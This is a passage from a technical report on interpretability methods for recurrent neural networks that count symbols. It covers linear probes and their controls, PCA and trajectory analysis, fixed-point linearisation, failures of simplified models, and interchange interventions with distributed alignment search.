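Each a adds 1, and every later symbol reduces its contribution by 10%. Among strings with the same number of a's, the final state is therefore lowest when all the a's come first and highest when they all come last. The table gives the range for each count.

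| Number of a's | Final states, length 6 | Final states, length 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1.90 | 1.12 to 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.98 to 2.71 | 1.78 to 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.79 to 3.44 | 2.51 to 3.44 |
| 5 | 3.69 to 4.10 | 3.32 to 4.10 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 4.22 to 4.69 |
| 7 | (none) | 5.22 |

At length 6 no two ranges overlap, so six thresholds give the right count for all 64 strings. The same thresholds work for every shorter string, because the a's have less time to fade. At length 7 the ranges for counts 2 and 3 overlap, as do those for 3 and 4 and for 4 and 5. For example, aaabbbb ends at 1.78 and bbbbbaa at 1.90, even though aaabbbb has more a's.

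The failure is easy to miss even at length 7. The best thresholds misclassify only 7 of the 128 strings, and a linear regression of the count on the state has an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 at length 6. By length 50, R² has fallen to 0.38. A string of ten a's followed by ten b's gives a final state of 2.27, which a probe using the thresholds from the short strings classifies as three a's.

With a smaller leak, 0.99 in place of 0.9, the counts first overlap on strings of length 20. The networks of Muškardin and colleagues read words of at most 15 symbols, which is a typical length in this literature. On such strings, a probe could not distinguish this unit from an exact counter unless it measured the spread of the states within each count.

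### What else varies with the count

A probe finds whatever in the hidden state predicts the label, and in most samples of strings, several other quantities predict the count well. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) calls such a quantity a nuisance, meaning an attribute that differs from the target but may be correlated with it. Two probes can have the same accuracy on held-out data even if one probe's score tracks the nuisance. Changing the nuisance while keeping the target fixed tells them apart.

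Position is the most obvious confound when probing for a count. In a^n b^n, the number of a's equals the number of steps until the first b arrives, so a probe could recover the count from a network that only tracks position. Random strings only partly weaken this link. If a and b are equally likely and states are sampled equally from positions 1 to 20, position alone accounts for 76% of the variance in the number of a's. Trained networks sometimes track position even when the task doesn't require it. For example, Suzgun and colleagues found LSTM units that counted the length of the string.

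Holding the length fixed removes position as a confound but ties the counts of a's and b's more closely together. In strings of exactly ten a's and b's, the number of a's is ten minus the number of b's, so a linear probe would recover the number of a's perfectly from a network that counts only b's. To separate the two counts, researchers can add a third symbol that the network should ignore, or fit a single set of probe weights to strings of several lengths.

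*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* tested for this kind of shortcut in a network that reads words of 100 symbols, in which the symbol a⁻¹ cancels an a. Separate linear probes recovered the number of a's, the number of a⁻¹'s and the difference between them from 256 activation values. On the reported subsets, the rounded outputs were correct in at least 99.2% of cases for the individual counts and in all cases for the difference. A baseline that received the true net coordinates and the current symbol, but no activations, was less accurate, so the hidden state evidently contained more information about the individual counts than these coordinates imply. But the researchers fitted a new probe at each position, and they note that their result doesn't show that one readout works at all positions. A counter in the sense of this report should allow the same readout at every position.

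The third nuisance is memory of recent symbols, which even an untrained network can have. A linear probe on the untrained one-unit contraction from the previous section, which multiplies its state by 0.4 at each step, predicts the number of a's in strings of length five with an R² of 0.46. The problem gets worse with more units. In an untrained linear network with five units whose states decay at different rates, the five state values determine the symbols of a length-five string through a system of linear equations. Some weighted sum of the units therefore equals the number of a's exactly, though no weighted sum does so for strings of length six. A comparison with untrained networks will reveal this problem only if the researcher matches the number of units and the lengths of the strings.

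### Controls for a probe

The best-known control replaces the labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's states. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe could learn to do only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control, and found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

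A string of a's and b's has only two "words", so the control for counting needs a different unit, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two position-based controls on language models. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, which shows how well a probe can do by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that position remains exactly as informative as before but the labels are otherwise random. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

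The second version applies directly to counts. A researcher shuffles the true counts among all strings of the same length and retrains the probe. To control for recency as well, the researcher can shuffle only among strings that share their last few symbols. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffled labels between whole sequences, so each sequence received all of another sequence's labels. The control probes were 50% accurate on parity tasks and 24% on bracket tasks, no better than guessing from position alone, while the real probes were between 99.97% and 100% accurate.

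*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that the best possible model for a random labelling is a pure memoriser, which makes the control an odd comparison for a task with real structure. Accuracy on the control also depends on the network as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, the accuracy fell substantially, so the trained network's states had been helping the probe to memorise. It seems safest to compare a real and a control probe on the same network, and not to rank different networks by their selectivity.

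Testing a probe on held-out strings is necessary, but it is a weak test when the network is small. If the hidden states form a few tight clusters, nearly every test string produces a state close to one in the probe's training data, so the probe will be right even if the researcher gave each cluster an arbitrary number. The researcher therefore has to exclude whole counts or whole lengths from the training data. Holding out lengths exposes the leaky accumulator. Holding out counts requires a regression, because a classifier can't predict a count that was missing from its training data.

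For example, suppose a researcher fits a regression to counts 0, 1 and 2 of the three-unit chain, whose states are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The third unit is off in all three states. If the fitting method gives unused entries a weight of zero, as the usual methods do, the regression adds the first two entries and predicts 2 for the state (1, 1, 1), where the count is 3. For an exact accumulator, the same procedure would predict every higher count correctly. Leaving out a count in the middle is a weaker test. With count 1 held out, the regression on the chain gives the first two entries equal weight and predicts the missing count correctly.

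However, a failed extrapolation doesn't show that a network has only a table of counts. In the halving network, the best linear fit to counts 0 to 5 is 4 − 4.57h, which can never predict more than 4 because the distance h is always positive. A regression on the logarithm of the distance would be exact for every count. (These are counts missing from the probe's data. The quantities that Grant and colleagues held out were missing from the network's own training, which tests something else.)

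The last control is to limit the probe, either by penalising large weights or by giving it only a few inputs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used 100 final states per condition from a language model, ten for each count. The state of such a model has far more than 100 entries, so by Cover's formula a boundary would normally exist for every labelling. The researchers reduced the states to 16 dimensions, assigned each one to the nearest class average, and fitted both steps on a separate set of states. This method decoded the final count with 99% accuracy when the model wrote out its reasoning and 24% when it did not. Dräger reduced the states of his tanh networks to two dimensions. After averaging the states over each copy of the sequence, he predicted the countdown on new sequences with an R² between 0.73 and 0.98. In each of the five networks, this was better than all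 32 random two-dimensional projections.

It is harder to say how strongly to penalize the probe. The usual method is to choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that regressions without a penalty decoded their target well, but changing the state along the directions they found did not change the output as it should. In a small transformer, this happened even when the data covered every possible input. Regressions with a penalty chosen by the effect of such changes mostly found directions that did change the output correctly, and the states vary a lot along these directions. So a probe can predict held-out data accurately even if changing the state along its direction does not have the expected effect on the output.

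### When a linear probe fails

All these controls guard against finding a count that isn't there. The opposite error is to conclude from a failed linear probe that the hidden state lacks the information. Csordás, Potts and colleagues reported a counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. All the networks learned the task, the smallest with 95% accuracy.

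Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own linear subspace, a set of directions that holds the token at that position. This was largely true in the networks with 512 and 1,024 units. When they exchanged the contents of a subspace between two runs, the output changed as predicted in 91% and 100% of cases, respectively. The exchange never worked in the networks with 48 and 64 units. In these smaller networks, the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. All positions shared the same directions and differed only in magnitude. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layer before it can reach the next.

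A one-dimensional version, based on their toy model, shows why a linear probe fails. Let each token be + or −, standing for 1 or −1, and let the state after three tokens be

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

For + − −, the state is 0.44. It is positive, so the first token is +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is −. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also −. This procedure recovers all eight sequences. However, no threshold on h can separate the sequences by their second token, which is −, −, +, +, −, −, +, + when the states are ordered from lowest to highest. The number of +'s in the same order is 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, so no threshold can separate counts of 1 from counts of 2 either. Both linear probes fail even though h determines the whole sequence.

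The probes on the trained GRUs behaved in the same way. For networks with 64 units, a linear probe decoded the sequences with 1% accuracy, a probe with a hidden layer with 4%, and a probe that removes one token at a time, at learned scales, with 97%. Small size alone did not cause the linear probe's low accuracy, since it reached 89% when Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output while repeating. Without that feedback, a network can't remove tokens one at a time, and these networks learned another format.

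To check that the network uses the layers, they replaced one token in the state with another by adding the difference between the two token vectors, scaled for the position. The 64-unit networks then produced the altered sequence in 87% of cases. When the scaling parameters were fixed instead of learned, the rate was 21%.

These networks store tokens and do not count, and the researchers found the onion to be the sole solution only in their smallest GRUs. That size limit offers little reassurance about counting experiments, because their networks are usually even smaller. The contraction networks of the 1990s also store the count as a magnitude. Linear probes can also fall short on networks that are not recurrent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure from language models more accurately than linear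 ones. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that a vision network relied on states from which a linear probe could barely read the count.

A more flexible probe only partly solves the problem, because with enough capacity it can count the symbols itself from a stored record of them. The peeling probe of Csordás and colleagues is more convincing than a general-purpose one because they derived its form from the way the gates close, so its success supports a specific account of how the network stores the sequence. For a network whose state seems to halve its distance to a fixed point at each *a*, the equivalent would be a regression on the logarithm of that distance, with the fixed point computed from the weights rather than fitted to the labels.

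## Projections and trajectories: does the state move like a counter?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most and, unlike a probe, needs no labels. Researchers often plot the state along the first two or three of these directions as the network reads a string. The plot can suggest how the network counts, but may omit the part of the state that determines the output. Measuring how each symbol moves the state is more direct.

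### What a PCA plot can omit

To make the plot, a researcher runs the network on a sample of strings, collects the hidden states and subtracts their mean from each one. The first principal component is the direction along which these centred states have the largest variance. The second is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors of the states' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The researcher then projects the states onto the first two components and colours each point by its count. Only the colouring uses labels. Grant and colleagues made such plots for their number-matching networks.

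If two components explain 90% of the variance, replacing every state with its projection onto them gives a mean squared error that is 10% of the states' mean squared distance from their mean. The 90% figure describes distances in one sample of strings. It does not mean that the projection keeps 90% of the information, or that the network would still answer 90% of strings correctly without the other components. Like clustering results, the figure also depends on how the researcher scales the hidden units.

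The first principal component can explain almost all the variance in the hidden state and still omit information the network can use. Suppose a two-unit network processing a^n b^n has the state (10c, 0.1p), where c is the number of b's still due and p is 1 if the first b has arrived and 0 otherwise. If c is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 5, and p is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 291.67 along the first axis and 0.0025 along the second, so the first component explains more than 99.999% of the total. But the strings a and aab both have c = 1, so they land on the same point when projected onto that component. They are not equivalent, because appending abb to a gives aabb, which is valid, while appending it to aab gives aababb, which is not. The network can easily recover p with a readout weight of 10 on the second unit.

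Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) showed in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* that trained networks can have the same property. They trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. In a network with small output weights, the first two components were enough to reconstruct the output with an R² of 0.99. In a network with large output weights, the same two components gave an R² of 0.005, and a good reconstruction took eight. The share of variance did not reveal this difference, since four components captured 90% of the variance in the first network and five did in the second.

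The plot of the second network was also misleading. In its first two components, the state rotated the same way for both cues, even though the outputs rotated in opposite directions. When the output weights are large, a small movement of the state is enough to produce the output, so the output can depend on directions with little variance. Schuessler and colleagues found the same contrast between small and large output weights on five tasks. Before interpreting a plot, a researcher can check for this problem by trying to reconstruct the network's outputs from the projected states.

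PCA can also make one variable look like several. If counts 0 to 3 are equally common in the three-unit saturated chain, the components explain 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance, although only the count varies. Along the second component, the states are at 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 0, so the plot shows an arch that could be mistaken for a second variable that rises and then falls. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) warn that PCA measures of dimension fail when the states lie on a strongly curved surface. As one alternative, they apply PCA separately to small neighbourhoods of points.

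### Measuring what each symbol does

A counter is defined by how it changes, so it is natural to measure the displacement h_t − h_{t−1} that a symbol causes. The researcher groups these displacements by symbol and by the count before the symbol. In the table, the task is to count a's and ignore b's, and the displacements for a come from a string of only a's.

| Ideal network | Displacement on each successive a | Displacement on b |
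|---|---|---|
| Exact accumulator | 1, 1, 1, 1 | None |
| Leaky accumulator | 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 | Minus 10% of the state |
| Distance halved at each a | −0.5, −0.25, −0.125, −0.0625 | None |
| Three-unit chain | Length 1 in a new direction three times, then none | None |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | Length 1.41, turned by 90 degrees each time | None |

If every a causes the same displacement and every b causes none, the state after n a's is the starting state plus n equal steps. This is an accumulator, at least over the range the researcher has tested. Unequal displacements are harder to interpret, because the halving network and the chain produce them and still count. The researcher needs to check whether the displacements follow a rule that still works at the next count. In the halving network, the rule is that each displacement is half the previous one.

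This test is worth doing even after a probe has succeeded. The leaky accumulator's states were perfectly separable by count on all strings of six symbols, but on those same strings the first a raises the state by 1 and the sixth a in a row raises it by only 0.59.

Shifts caused by symbols that the network should ignore need to be measured separately. If each b moves the state by 2% of the distance between adjacent counts, 50 b's move it by a whole count. The shift is harmless, however, if it only records the latest symbol in a direction that does not affect the count.

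Comparing ab with ba from each state the network visits is enough to test whether order matters. Any reordering of a string can be made by repeatedly swapping neighbouring symbols, so if no such swap changes the state, no reordering does. In the leaky accumulator, ab takes the state h to 0.81h + 0.9 and ba takes it to 0.81h + 1, a difference of 0.1 for every h. A network may also pass if ab and ba lead to different but equivalent states.

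The last test is to measure the displacements on strings longer than those in training. An exact accumulator keeps taking equal steps, the chain stops after its last state, and the leaky accumulator slows down as it approaches 10. The stopping or slowing can be visible before the network's first wrong answer.

Aitken and colleagues made such measurements on networks that classify texts. In their artificial language, each of three classes has one evidence word, a fourth word is neutral, and the correct class is the one whose word occurs most often. More than 97% of the variance in the hidden states was in two dimensions, where the states filled a triangle. An evidence word moved the state towards its class's corner by about the same amount wherever it appeared in the text, and the neutral word hardly moved it on average. In networks trained on news articles, the effect of a word was also fairly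 uniform across the triangle, so word order had little influence on the answer.

These networks tracked the differences between the three class counts rather than the counts themselves. A text with 2, 1 and 0 words for the three classes leads to the same answer as one with 3, 2 and 1, so the network needs only the differences, which two numbers can hold. When Aitken and colleagues instead trained networks to make two independent yes-or-no decisions, the states filled a square. In both cases, the number of dimensions matched the number of quantities the task required. But most of these results are for GRUs, whose state entries are bounded and so cannot keep changing by equal steps indefinitely.

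### Fixed points and linearisation

Between one relevant symbol and the next, a network has to hold its count. Researchers study this by looking for fixed points, which are solutions of F(h*, x) = h*, where F is the state update and x is an input that stays the same. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of recurrent networks, the approach began with Sussillo and Barak. It minimises

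q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

starting from many different states, usually ones that the network visits. Where q reaches zero, the point is fixed. Where q is merely tiny, the state moves so slowly that researchers usually treat the point as fixed too.

A network's fixed points depend on its input x. The leaky accumulator has a fixed point at 0 when the input is b and at 10 when it is a. An exact accumulator has no fixed point for a, but every state is fixed for b, so it can hold any count. Many studies search for fixed points with x set to zero, but a network with one-hot inputs never receives a zero vector. For such a network, the search should use the symbol that is supposed to leave the count unchanged.

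The next step is to find out what happens to a state close to a fixed point. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j says how much unit i of the new state changes when unit j of the old state changes slightly. If Δ_t is the distance from the fixed point at step t, written as a vector, then

Δ_t ≈ J Δ_{t−1}

After k steps, a displacement along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ has therefore changed by a factor of λ^k. An eigenvalue of 1 preserves the displacement, which means that the network can hold a count in that direction. If the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, the displacement falls to 37% after τ steps, where

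τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

For λ = 0.9, this time constant is about 9.5 steps, and for λ = 0.99 it is about 99.5. An eigenvalue that looks close to 1 in a plot may therefore be too small to keep a count over long strings.

A single fixed point with an eigenvalue of 1 is not enough to hold many different counts. The unit h' = tanh(h) has one fixed point, at 0, with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. But a state that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.46 after one step and to 0.30 after ten, because the linear approximation holds only very near 0. To hold many counts in this way, a network needs a line of fixed points, each with an eigenvalue close to 1 along the line. The eigenvalues in other directions should have magnitudes below 1, so that the state returns to the line after a disturbance. This arrangement is called a line attractor. The a^n b^n networks that count by shrinking and stretching a distance have no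 line attractor, so its absence does not show that a network cannot count.

### Counting positive and negative words

The standard example of the whole method is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019). They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, GRUs and plain networks, to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

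The first analysis was PCA on the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews, where two or three components explained about 90% of the variance. The states of untrained networks on the same reviews had a much higher dimension, so training had produced the low-dimensional structure. In the plot, positive words moved the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words had little effect.

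This looked like a line attractor, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested whether it was one. They set the input to zero, which was very close to the average input vector over all words. From random starting states, the network's state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that pointed in the direction of the readout weights. At these points, the slowest direction had a time constant of hundreds to thousands of words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest were faster. In a review of average length, about 175 words, the first word would keep 84% of its effect to the end with a time constant of 1,000 words, but only 17% with a time constant of 100.

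The final check was whether words move the state along the line. Let K be the matrix of derivatives of the state update with respect to the input, so that K x is the immediate push from a word x. Its lasting effect is approximately

r (ℓ · K x)

Here ℓ and r are the left and right eigenvectors of J for the slowest direction. The number in brackets is how much of the push the network retains, and r is the direction in which it retains it. This number had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones. The vector r pointed along the line of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks' main activity was "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used".

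This is strong evidence for a running total, but the linear description could not replace the network. It predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, and over many steps these errors accumulated and the predicted path moved away from the true one. The linearised LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original LSTM. A linear network trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the loss of accuracy came from the approximation, not from a lack of power in linear networks.

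A running total also ignores word order, but the networks were somewhat sensitive to it. In the follow-up study, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffling the words of each review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4%. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the state off the line, where the next words had a different effect, and the state returned over 5 to 10 steps. These movements were in directions missing from the first two principal components, so a plot of those components would not have shown them. The researchers found them only by looking for words that changed how the network responded to later words. When they removed these directions from the state at every step, the network could no longer handle phrases containing such words, but it continued to add up positive and negative words.

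The GRU also gave extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review, so by the tests above it is not an exact counter. The first words had a larger effect because the initial state was far from the line, in the region where "extremely" would have put it. The last words counted for more because a word's effect on the output was larger at first and took about 50 steps to settle. Removing the beginning effect alone lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and removing the end effect alone lowered it by 0.05.

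Researchers still use the method. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applied it to networks that sort user requests into seven classes, and found both stable fixed points and saddles. A saddle attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others.

### Running sums and discrete outputs without the expected fixed points

Networks trained on the same task often have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, showed that the task does not necessarily require this arrangement. In one of their tasks, networks read two noisy streams of numbers and output the running sum of whichever stream a cue selected. They trained 40 tanh networks in the ordinary way, with ten random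 starts at each of four weight scales, and all 40 kept the sum on a line of approximate fixed points, with one line for each cue.

They then trained further networks with a penalty on how well their activity could linearly predict that of an ordinary network. The penalty excluded the directions that feed the readout, since any network that solves the task must have similar activity there. The new networks also produced the running sum, but their states oscillated. Their fixed points were unstable, none had an eigenvalue near 1, and the states did not move along them.

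The ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions, but one of the penalised networks did moderately better when the input was very noisy and remained reliable on longer trials. Ordinary training apparently favours the line of fixed points, but it isn't the only solution. A researcher who finds no such line should still run the displacement tests before ruling out a running sum.

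A plot can also suggest discrete states when the network's dynamics have no corresponding fixed points. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained ReLU networks to imitate hidden Markov models. Such a model jumps at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. The networks received random noise as input and learned to produce sequences with the same statistics. The trained networks had no fixed points matching the model's states, though one for each state would be the obvious guess.

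Without input, the networks settled at a single fixed point, but with noise the state moved around closed loops. It lingered in slow regions, each with its own output probabilities, and crossed quickly between them. Torre and colleagues measured how many steps passed, starting from each location, before the most likely output changed. This took more than eight steps in the slow regions and fewer than two in the crossings. In the zones in between, small random inputs could start a crossing.

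In the network that imitated a two-state model, two groups of three units triggered the crossings between regions. Silencing these units kept the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Linearising around the single fixed point revealed little of this, because the network spends its time away from that point when it receives noise.

The number of slow regions was also a poor guide to the number of states in the model. For models whose states form a chain, the networks did not add slow regions as the number of states rose from two to five. They represented the finer differences in output probabilities by changing how the readout directions aligned with the loop. A researcher who clustered the hidden states and counted each slow region as one state would have found too few states. The counting networks in this report receive symbols instead of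 noise, so they are unlikely to use the same mechanism. But the result is a good reason to study a network under the inputs it receives, not only at rest.

### When a simplified network fails on new inputs

Researchers can test whether a projection keeps the information the network needs. After every step, they replace the hidden state with its projection onto the first few components and let the network continue from there. If the outputs match those of the original network, the omitted components were unnecessary for those inputs, though they may still be necessary for others.

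The three-unit chain, on which a regression fitted to low counts failed, also shows how a projection fitted to low counts can fail. If a researcher applies PCA to the hidden states from strings with at most two a's, a simplified network that keeps two components gets all of these strings right. On aaa, however, the projection switches the third unit off, so the simplified network outputs 2 while the original outputs 3. From the simplified network, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the original cannot count beyond 2.

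Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found such failures in trained transformers. They trained two-layer models on strings with 20 kinds of brackets nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models appeared to do this by computing the nesting depth, which is a count, in the first layer and using it in the second to decide which earlier position to attend to. The researchers simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer, either by projecting them onto a few directions with a method closely related to PCA or by replacing each with the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres.

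On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was about 75% accurate. A simplified version with eight dimensions did badly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

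The likely reason is that the directions with the most variance captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even. These features are often enough for familiar strings, but new ones can require the exact depth. Fitting the projection to more varied strings might help, as Friedman and colleagues suggest, but a feature that matters for new inputs can still account for little variance in any sample.

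A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. The original model spreads its attention over several positions. When the researchers made it attend only to the highest-scoring one, its predictions hardly changed except on deeply nested strings, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate. Describing a leaky accumulator as an exact one would be a similar mistake, because the description would match the network on short strings but give correct counts on long strings where the network fails.

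The researchers repeated the projection test on models that predict the next character of computer code, trained on Java and tested on both Java and other programming languages. The simplified models were less faithful on the new languages, especially for closing brackets and repeated names, which require the model to find a particular earlier character. For one attention component, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps to predict the bracket.

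These are transformers, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The problem could well be worse in a recurrent network, where each step starts from the previous simplified state, so errors can build up as they did in the linearised LSTM. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying training dynamics, recommends testing an explanation on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. For a counting network, these would include higher counts, longer strings, and strings with the same count but different endings. The simplified network should match the original's outputs on all of them, including its mistakes.

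## Changing the hidden state to test whether the count is used

Probes, plots and lists of displacements describe a network that runs undisturbed. To find out whether the network uses a count, a researcher has to change the part of the hidden state that seems to hold it. If the output then changes as a counting program's would after the same change to its count, the network relies on that part of the state.

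### Swapping a count between two runs

In the matching task of Grant and colleagues, for example, a network that reads three demonstration tokens and then the trigger (dddt) should emit three response tokens (rrr) and then the end marker.

Grant and colleagues call the two programs described earlier Up-Down and Up-Up. Up-Down stops when its single count returns to zero, and Up-Up stops when its demonstration and response counts are equal. Both also have a phase variable that records whether the trigger has arrived.

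Suppose one run (the source) has read ddd and another (the target) has read dtr. In the Up-Down program, the count is 3 in the source and 0 in the target, and the target would emit the end marker next. Copying the 3 into the target without changing the target's phase makes the program emit rrr and then the end marker. The researcher makes the same change in the network by replacing the part of the target's hidden state that supposedly holds the count with the same part of the source's. If the network also emits rrr and then the end marker, it has passed one interchange intervention.

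The same pair of strings gives a different prediction for the Up-Up program. After dtr, both of its counts are 1. Copying in a demonstration count of 3 leaves two responses remaining, so the program emits rr and stops. Changing a variable can therefore distinguish two programs that give the same output on every ordinary string.

A researcher can also copy the phase. In the Up-Down program, this returns the run that has read dtr to the demonstration phase with a count of 0. If the run next reads dt, it should emit a single r and stop.

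An interchange intervention is informative only if it leaves part of the target's state in place. In the first example, the network must combine the source's count with the target's phase. A recurrent network's future outputs depend only on its state and the symbols still to come, so if the entire hidden state were copied, the target run would behave exactly like the source run, whatever algorithm the network uses.

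Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network does what the program predicts:

IIA = (swaps with the predicted output) / (all swaps)

Grant and colleagues scored a swap as correct only if the network got every remaining response token and the end marker right. Chance accuracy is hard to define for this measure. When the source and target have the same count, the program predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing would be scored as correct.

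Unlike a linear probe, a swap does not depend on how the network spaces its counts. Suppose the network that halves a distance at each a keeps its phase in a separate unit. A linear regression decoded most of its counts incorrectly, but copying the distance from one run to another transfers the count exactly, because the researcher never has to convert the distance into a number.

### Rotating the state before the swap

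The hard part is finding which piece of the hidden state to copy, because a network may spread the count over many units that each encode other information too.

Suppose a two-unit network mixes the count c with the phase p, which is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it:

h₁ = (c − p)/√2, and h₂ = (c + p)/√2

After ddd the state is (2.12, 2.12), and after dtr it is (−0.71, 0.71). Copying only the first unit from the ddd state into the dtr state gives (2.12, 0.71). This corresponds to a count of 2 and a phase of −1, which no string produces. The output would probably make no sense, even though the network keeps a correct count.

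Rotating the state by 45 degrees solves the problem. In the rotated coordinates, the source is (3, 0) and the target is (0, 1), so copying the first coordinate from source to target gives (3, 1). Rotating back gives (1.41, 2.83), which is the state the network uses for a count of 3 in the response phase.

Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. Its swap is

h_new = Q⁻¹((I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source)

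Q is the rotation (strictly, any orthogonal matrix, so it may also reflect), I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros elsewhere. The formula rotates both states, takes the assigned coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back.

The researcher finds Q by gradient descent, without changing the network. For each pair of strings, the program supplies the output that should follow the swap. The network continues from h_new, and gradient descent adjusts Q to bring the network's output closer to the program's. Grant and colleagues trained a separate rotation for each variable, using 10,000 swaps for each, and measured the IIA on held-out swaps. In their main results, they copied either 16 or 64 of the 128 coordinates, whichever worked better.

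DAS trains Q to make the network pass the test, whereas a probe is trained only to predict a label. With DAS, as with probes, a high score could reflect what the researcher's map has learned. How much this matters depends on which maps the researcher allows.

### What the matching networks did

Grant and colleagues trained five GRUs and five LSTMs on each version of the task and analysed them once they were more than 99% accurate. The tests included the four quantities held out of training. One of these was 4, so the networks had seen a fourth demonstration token in every longer sequence, but never the trigger right after it. A network that relied on a lookup table with an unrelated entry for each quantity would have had no entry for a trigger at that point. Success on the held-out quantities is therefore some evidence that the networks learned a general rule, though it does not show how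 they would perform above 20.

The main version had three kinds of demonstration token and a different token for responses. In the first two principal components of one GRU, the state moved in steps along a line during the demonstration phase. The trigger made it jump at right angles to that line, and it then moved back along a parallel line during the response phase. The Up-Down program would look like this if the count and the phase had perpendicular directions.

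The swaps fit the Up-Down program better than the Up-Up program. With rotations, swapping the Up-Down count gave an IIA of 94.6% in the GRUs and 99.3% in the LSTMs, while swapping the Up-Up program's two counts gave IIAs between 42% and 54%. With only one kind of demonstration token, the GRUs' IIA for the Up-Down count was slightly lower, at 90.8%.

The 20-unit LSTM described earlier shows why the rotation matters. Copying its two most count-like units worked in only 39.9% of trials. When Grant and colleagues used the more flexible linear maps described below to find a single direction in the same network, copying the value along that direction worked in 82.6% of trials. The state moved along this direction in nearly equal steps as the demonstration tokens arrived, took one more step the same way at the trigger, and moved back two steps at the first response. Many units contributed to both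 the count and the phase, which explains why copying only two of them usually failed.

The count was not perfectly discrete, however. In a GRU with 128 units, the IIA declined fairly smoothly as the counts grew larger and as the difference between the source's and the target's counts increased. Grant and colleagues therefore call these variables "graded". They point out that people show similar effects when they compare numbers, being slower or less accurate with large numbers and with close ones. (The match is partial, because a small difference makes the comparison harder for people, while a large one makes the swap harder for the network.)

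The decline at high counts may come from the test as well as the network. Grant and colleagues chose the quantity uniformly from 1 to 20 and then a random position in the sequence. Every sequence includes a count of 1, but only the longest sequences reach 20. Among positions in the demonstration phase, a count of 1 is therefore about 72 times as common as a count of 20, so the rotation is trained on far fewer examples of high counts. Low counts were also more common in the network's own training. Training the rotation on balanced counts could separate the two explanations.

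IIA and task accuracy rose at about the same time during training and levelled off together. The matching networks therefore seem to have developed a shared count as they learned the task, whereas the parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe first memorised separate answers and unified them later. But the two studies measured different things, and an IIA curve might miss a brief period of memorisation.

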